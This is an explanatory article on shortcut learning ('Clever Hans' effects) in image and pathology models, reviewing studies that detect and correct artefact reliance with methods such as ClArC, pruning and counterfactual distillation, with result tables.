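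Suppose a picture with two pixels differs from its nearest neighbour by 3 and 1. The squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. This difference is the sum of a shared, low-frequency part, (2, 2), and an alternating, high-frequency part, (1, −1). Their squared lengths are 8 and 2, so the low frequency contributes 80% of the score and the high frequency 20%.

In the real pictures, the defects showed mostly in the middle frequencies. The high frequencies contained toothbrush hairs, wood grain and the print on capsules, none of which usually indicates a defect. The researchers therefore tested a different way of shrinking the pictures. They replaced a fast method, which copies single pixels and leaves the pictures grainy, with a better one that smooths the transitions between pixels, as a factory might do in a routine software update. D2Neighbors' F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms,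 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

The detector missed more defects when the pictures improved, because fine grain in the earlier pictures had been raising every score. Without the grain, many defective products scored below the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold might recover some of the lost detections, but only if the factory noticed the problem.

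The score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. It dropped most on toothbrushes, from 0.89 to 0.64. The researchers suggest that smoothing made the thin, bent hairs too faint for the pretrained network to detect.

### Repairs inside the shared model

Developers could correct each downstream model separately, but they would have to repeat the work for every new task. Kauffmann and colleagues instead changed the unsupervised models. In an early layer of CLIP, they removed the feature maps (sets of neurons that respond to the same pattern across the picture) that reacted most strongly to text. They then trained the truck classifier on the altered representation:

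| Feature maps removed | Original trucks | Trucks with logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing 5 or 10 maps restored the accuracy. Removing 20 eliminated the logo's effect but lowered the classifier's accuracy on all trucks by about four points, presumably because some of those maps carried useful information about the vehicles. Choosing the right number therefore requires a test with logos, which someone can build only after finding the problem.

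The researchers blurred every picture before training and using the anomaly detectors. D2Neighbors then scored 0.93 with the new resizing method and PatchCore 0.96, both above their original scores. Blurring is safe only if no important defect is as fine as the noise, which seems to be true for these five products.

The preprint reports no such repair for the fish or the X-rays. The value of the CLIP repair again depends on what the model is used for. Someone who uses CLIP to sort photographs of shop signs would not want a version that is worse at reading text, and a change to the shared model affects that user too.

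### Newer image models

These experiments used an old version of CLIP. Newer versions use transformers, which pass information between parts of a picture through components called attention heads. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) at Fraunhofer HHI examined four of these newer versions and found more than 220 cases in which a model relied on something unexpected, including text in the picture and artefacts of the dataset. Larger versions did better but still had the problem.

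Their study also tested CLIP as a classifier without further training, which works by comparing pictures with written class names. Used this way, CLIP resisted spurious correlations better than classifiers trained on its representation did, but it was worse at handling ambiguous words and text in pictures. Whether a classifier inherits a shortcut therefore depends partly on how the downstream developer uses the model. In a medical version of CLIP for skin lesions, Dreyer and colleagues found that a trained classifier used a red tint as evidence against melanoma. When they added red to the pictures, the share of melanomas it recognised fell from 80.5% to 59.9%.

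Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, found that a small number of attention heads in the later half of the model read text in pictures. They switched off at most about 10% of the heads. In one large version, accuracy on pictures with misleading words rose from 46.7% to 68.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one point. Adding misleading words to a picture is an attack, not a Clever Hans effect, but both seem to involve the same components. The head most specialised in text also responded to ordinary ImageNet pictures with watermarks or copyright tags.

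This repair is also limited because it protects only the summary of the whole picture, while systems that combine CLIP with a language model often use the information about separate parts too. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), text-sensitive heads in a larger CLIP model respond specifically to writing, while those in a smaller one overlap with heads that respond to borders in general. Switching off the smaller model's text-sensitive heads therefore probably removes more than the ability to read.

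So far, the Berlin researchers have mostly adapted their explanation tools to language models. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) applied BiLRP to pairs of sentences. When the researchers rebuilt a sentence by adding its words in order of BiLRP score, its representation approached that of the full sentence faster than with the other methods they compared. This result supports the explanations but doesn't show how common Clever Hans effects are in language models.

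### Hospital signatures in pathology

The largest follow-up concerns models for microscope images of tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which leaves traces in the images that are unrelated to disease. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 foundation models on images from 34 medical centres and found that all were sensitive to these differences. BIFOLD reports that simple classifiers could identify the hospital from the models' representations alone with 88–98% accuracy. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026.

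A representation that encodes which hospital a tissue sample came from leads to a Clever Hans effect only if a downstream model relies on that information. Some models do, and one labelled a clearly malignant sample as normal because the tissue came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

An earlier study by de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, shows how such errors come about. For each image, they looked up the 50 others with the most similar representations and calculated a robustness index:

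R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

If 30 of the 50 neighbours have the same cancer type and 40 come from the same hospital (an image can count in both groups), R is 30/40, or 0.75. Of ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. The researchers then took images that a simple classifier had got wrong and checked where the misleading neighbours came from. With five hospitals, 20% of them would come from the same hospital as the image by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

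Models differ widely in how strongly their representations cluster by hospital. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) measured this clustering and reported scores from 0.028 for the model KEEP to 0.686 for PLIP. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, several foundation models were fairly robust to changes of stain and scanner, especially when the training data for the task included a few slides with varied staining.

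Repairs have helped here too. Kömen and colleagues corrected for hospital differences after training, which considerably reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (2026), Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues trained a small add-on to a foundation model with strongly altered images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information afterwards.

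### Data or learning method?

Kauffmann and colleagues make the stronger claim that Clever Hans effects in unsupervised models arise less from the data than from the learning method. Captions often repeat the text in a picture or name the people in it, so detecting both helps CLIP match pictures to captions. SimCLR and BarlowTwins have to match two crops of one picture, and a person in the middle is more likely to appear in both crops than a logo in the corner. These explanations fit the models' behavior.

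The comparison has limits. CLIP learned from captioned internet images, so it differs from the other two unsupervised models in its data as well as its method. The supervised baseline had an advantage because its ImageNet training labels include the kinds of truck and fish used in the test, so it very likely learned to recognise them. The ImageNet comparison also covers only three unsupervised models, and all the experiments use images.

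The anomaly results may be the best evidence for the claim, because the researchers varied the detector and kept the data the same. D2Neighbors can add up the plain differences between pixels, their squares or their fourth powers. Higher powers give more weight to a few large differences and less to noise spread across the image. When the resizing method changed, the F1 score fell by 0.19 with plain differences, 0.12 with squares and 0.08 with fourth powers. So the detector's design affects how much the noise matters, at least in a simple detector.

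The pathology work suggests that data matter too. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness across the 20 models that Kömen and colleagues studied. Variety may matter more than quantity. BIFOLD reports that larger models with more diverse data did best, and *HERO* (2026) cites a finding that pathology models learn more from a variety of slides than from many image sections of each slide. These comparisons also cannot separate the causes, because the finished models differ in several ways at once.

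Models trained on images and text together were also among the most robust in pathology, whereas CLIP, which was trained in the same way, was the model that relied on the logo. A likely reason is that captions on the internet often mention logos, while pathologists describe the tissue in their reports and have little reason to mention the scanner. If so, the effect depends on the combination of method and data, and neither can be said to contribute more in general. Researchers could test this directly by using several methods to train models on the same pictures, with and without the artefact.

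Müller and Montavon, two of the senior researchers behind the claim, have since argued with Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) that removing an artefact from the data keeps the shortcut from returning when someone trains a new model. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, they added watermarks to every handwritten 6 in a collection of digits, used explanations to remove most of the traces, and trained new classifiers. The new classifiers' accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that of classifiers trained on clean digits. But these were small supervised models, and the researchers supplied the location of the watermark.

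## Removing shortcuts, and how well it works

The simplest way to remove a known shortcut is to delete the affected images and retrain the model. Anders and colleagues point out that this also throws away useful examples, since the tagged photographs do show horses, and that retraining a large model can be very expensive. The Berlin researchers have therefore looked for ways to correct an existing model. Their methods differ mainly in how much someone has to know about the artefact beforehand.

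### When the artefact is known

Anders and colleagues first had to find artefacts in ImageNet, which has too many classes to inspect every group of relevance maps. They extended SpRAy with a score for how clearly the maps of a class separate into groups, so that people could start with the most suspicious classes. They checked the score by examining the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones by hand. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of a likely artefact. In the other two sets, the ranking predicted artefacts little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had them.

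The search turned up watermarks on cartons and garbage trucks, grey borders around mountain bikes, and mannequin heads above stoles. The search still needed human judgement. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct of 32 groups contained good examples, and only the third showed the shortcut, men's upper bodies.

To correct the models, the researchers developed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). It relies on a concept activation vector, a direction in one layer's activations that represents the artefact. To find this vector, they record the layer's activations for images of one class, some with the artefact and some without, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and moving an image's activations along it has roughly the effect of adding the artefact.

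Projective ClArC removes this direction from every image:

h(a) = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

Here a is the list of activations, v is the artefact direction (with length 1), and z is the average activation of images without the artefact. If v is (1, 0) and a is (3, 4), removing the direction leaves (0, 4). The last term then adds back the average value along v for clean images. If that is 0.5, the result is (0.5, 4). All images now have the same value along v, so the later layers can't use it to tell classes apart. But a badly estimated direction can erase useful information too. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the removal would leave (0, 0), losing the useful 4 as well.

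Augmentative ClArC does the opposite. It adds the artefact, or its direction, to images of other classes and trains the model further, so that the artefact no longer indicates one class. A later version, Right Reason ClArC, came from Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024) in *From Hope to Safety*. It trains the model further with a penalty on sensitivity to the artefact:

loss = classification error + λ(g·v)²

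Here g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations instead of the pixels, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If g is (2, 1) and v is (1, 0), the penalty is 4λ, and training can reduce it by making the output depend less on the first activation.

Anders and colleagues tested the augmentative version on handwritten digits after colouring 20% of the examples of one digit. When they coloured every test digit, the accuracy of some models fell from about 99% to as little as 10%. After the correction, all the models did about as well as on the ordinary test. The results were more mixed on ImageNet, where they pasted the artefact into every test picture. The correction clearly helped with a watermark of Chinese characters on cartons and with the cutting pattern of jigsaw puzzles. It made little difference for the garbage truck watermark, which had hardly affected the uncorrected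 model's accuracy.

The researchers tested Projective ClArC on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which colourful plasters appear only next to harmless moles. A model that takes a plaster as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer. When they added the plaster direction to the activations in a late layer, the average probability of the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and Projective ClArC brought it back to 0.96.

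That recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the method removed the same direction that the test had added. Anders and colleagues acknowledged this and also compared relevance maps of unaltered photographs before and after the correction. The correction reduced the relevance of the plasters and increased that of the moles. This is better evidence, though it comes from a few examples.

The method did worse on Adience, a collection of faces in which shirt collars mostly appear on men. The direction for "collar" also seemed to include uncovered ears, and the correction did not reliably reduce the relevance of collars on women. The correction fixed some of the model's wrong answers and spoiled a smaller share of its right ones. But because 94% of the answers had been right to begin with, it spoiled more answers than it fixed, and overall accuracy fell.

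### When nobody has seen the artefact

ClArC is no help to someone who downloads a model and has only clean pictures to test it with. The maps all look sensible because no picture contains the artefact. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, propose weakening whatever these approved pictures do not use. They multiply the activation of each neuron by

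c = m / (m + λ)

where m is the average squared activation on the approved pictures and λ sets the strength of the pruning. With λ = 1, a neuron that responds strongly to horses and has m = 9 keeps 90% of its activation. A neuron that responds only to copyright tags has m = 0 and falls silent. Explanations play a smaller part in this rule than one might expect, since they only help the user decide which pictures to approve.

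One neuron often serves several purposes, so the preferred version prunes combinations of neurons. If two neurons always rise and fall together on approved pictures, while a tag raises only the first, pruning them separately would keep both. The combined version keeps the shared direction, (1, 1), and removes the opposed one, (1, −1). This weakens a tag signal of (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) but doesn't eliminate it.

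Linhardt and colleagues usually worked with 700 approved images per class. On the skin-lesion data, no method fully removed the model's reliance on the coloured plasters. Only the combined version raised accuracy on pictures with plasters by more than 10 percentage points, and it lost no accuracy on clean ones. Ordinary retraining on the clean pictures improved accuracy on other clean pictures but barely helped on those with plasters. Leaving an artefact out of new training data is evidently not enough to stop a model from relying on it.

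The method also worked on text. The researchers added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive film reviews in the training data. The resulting model was 92.4% accurate on normal reviews, but its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when every review ended with the sentence. Pruning raised that accuracy to 88.8% and lowered accuracy on normal reviews to 90.1%.

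The main risk of pruning is that the approved pictures do not cover everything the model needs. When a model searched photographs of celebrities for blond people, pruning helped it find more blond men and more blond people in neckties. But the pruned model found fewer blond people in blurred pictures and among people wearing hats, where the hair is hard to see and weaker clues are useful. Pruning also did not improve results for the mountain bikes with grey borders, perhaps because the border had little effect to begin with.

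As with the repair to CLIP, nobody can tune the strength of the pruning against an artefact they have not seen. Linhardt and colleagues suggest pruning as hard as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on clean pictures to between 1% and 5%. This is a rule of thumb, and the best value varied between datasets in their experiments.

### Counterfactual images and a teacher

Pruning cannot distinguish a rare but useful feature from a harmful one, whereas a person who knows the subject often can. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses this knowledge without requiring anyone to name the artefact in advance:

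1. An image generator changes each picture as little as possible until the model changes its answer.
2. A teacher decides whether the altered picture really belongs to the new class.
3. If only the artefact has changed, the picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The researchers train the model further on the enlarged collection.

Suppose a model has learned that blond people are usually women. To turn "blond" into "not blond", the generator may make a blond woman look like a man without changing the hair. The teacher labels the person as still blond, which adds a picture of a blond man that the training data lacked. The altered pictures can also reveal shortcuts that a heatmap would hardly show, such as the size of an object or the colour of the whole image.

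*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) measures results by average-group accuracy. This is the mean of the accuracies on four groups of test pictures, with and without the artefact in each of two classes. A model that relies only on the artefact gets two groups right and two wrong, so it scores 50% on average and 0% in its worst group.

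Most of their experiments replaced the human teacher with an "oracle", a second model trained on data without the spurious correlation. A human teacher also worked on simple pictures of squares, though not as well as the oracle. With a teacher that answered at random, the model did no better than guessing, so the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not just from having more pictures.

CFKD's results also depend on the image generator. With the researchers' own generator, average-group accuracy rose from 55.3% to 78.7% on tissue images from two hospitals. With three older generators, it stayed the same or fell. CFKD also helped less with a classifier built on UNI, a pathology foundation model, raising its accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2%. A simpler method that retrains only the last layer reached 73.6%.

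### A direct comparison

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared CFKD with two ClArC methods and two methods that do not use explanations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group. Group DRO trains the whole model and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. The researchers used five datasets:

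| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Healthy tissue or breast cancer | Colour cast from the hospital |
| Follicles | Early or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

The researchers made two versions of each dataset except Follicles. In the symmetric version, the misleading feature matches the class in 98% of the pictures, which leaves two small minority groups. In the asymmetric version, the feature is rare in one class and appears in half the pictures of the other, which leaves one such group. Each version has 1,000 pictures for training and validation. Each minority group has only 8 pictures for training and 2 for validation, which the researchers use to choose between versions of a corrected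 model. Follicles has 1,507 pictures in total and larger minority groups.

All the models were ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. These are the results in per cent when DFR, Group DRO and the ClArC methods received the true group labels. Each cell gives average-group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, and the last row is the plain mean of the nine rows above it:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right Reason ClArC | CFKD |
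|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
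| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
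| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

The methods based on explanations generally did better, and CFKD had the highest average-group accuracy in six of the nine cases. Its lead in worst-group accuracy was much smaller, at about three points over Right Reason ClArC. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy. The researchers could not find out why, because only an expert in pathology can judge whether an altered tissue image is realistic.

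Delzer and Bender found that Projective ClArC improved average-group accuracy in every case, although Anders and colleagues had written that it would not make a model generalise better. The two claims are compatible because Delzer and Bender trained the later layers further after removing the artefact direction, so the model could adapt.

Bender helped to develop CFKD, and both researchers had worked on the 2025 paper, whose main CFKD scores reappear in this study, so the two papers don't confirm each other. The comparison also put DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend using pictures that the model has not seen, but here DFR mostly got 32 training pictures that the model already classified almost perfectly, so there was little left to learn from them.

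CFKD used an oracle trained on balanced data, which a real user would not have. A human teacher would have to judge about 4,000 altered pictures, four for each original. Labelling 1,000 pictures by group would be quicker, but only for someone who already knew the artefact.

Delzer and Bender also tried to get the group labels from SpRAy, as a user without such knowledge might. They obtained usable labels in only five of the nine cases, and the results were mostly worse:

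| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right Reason ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
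| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

SpRAy worked well on Squares, where the misleading feature is simple. On symmetric Smiling, it put 30 pictures in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, and only 6 of them belonged there. On Blond, it often grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on a plot. They doubt that someone who did not already know what the artefact was could have done this.

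The tiny validation groups also made model selection unreliable. A group of two pictures can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single picture moves the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A search through many settings will therefore often pick a model that got those two pictures right by luck. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, Right Reason ClArC produced a model about as good as the best one with true labels, but a much worse one had a higher validation score. CFKD avoids some of this because it needs no group labels. It selects a model by the share of altered pictures whose class really changed, according to the teacher.

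The researchers started from one trained model per dataset, used one type of network and studied one misleading feature at a time, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than it looks in the table, especially where the gaps are small. The evidence that correction can help is much stronger, since most methods improved most models.

### Correcting explanations or data

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues in Darmstadt proposed involving the user earlier (*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations*, 2020). As Anders and colleagues describe it, a person looks at explanations while the model is still training. When the model relies on an artefact, the person supplies copies of the picture in which noise or another pattern replaces the artefact, so that it stops being useful. A related method, Right for the Right Reasons, penalises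 the model for giving high relevance to areas that the user has marked as irrelevant.

Anders and colleagues object to such penalties because a model can learn to produce acceptable explanations without changing what it relies on. This objection applies less to the altered copies, which change the training data directly. But a user must first recognise an artefact, and can replace it only if it occupies a definite part of the picture. CFKD involves the easier task of judging whether the altered picture still belongs to its original class.

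Schnake and colleagues clean the data instead of the model, as they did with the watermarked digits. Their method, DictXAI, published in October 2026, describes each input as a weighted sum of patterns from a fixed dictionary, plus a remainder:

x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + d₀

For handwritten digits, the patterns d₁, d₂, … can be short strokes. The method keeps most of the weights α at zero, so only a few patterns describe each picture, and the remainder d₀ makes the sum match the original exactly. One way to measure a pattern's relevance is to subtract it from the picture and see how much the model's output changes. If the output for the digit "6" falls from 10 to 4 without a pattern, that pattern's relevance is 10 − 4 = 6. Someone who recognises the pattern as part of a watermark can then remove it from the data.

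A ClArC correction in one layer, by contrast, may leave the model another way to detect the artefact, and it doesn't carry over to a different network. But this way of cleaning the data only works if the artefact can be subtracted. A watermark can be, but it is hard to see how follicle size could be.
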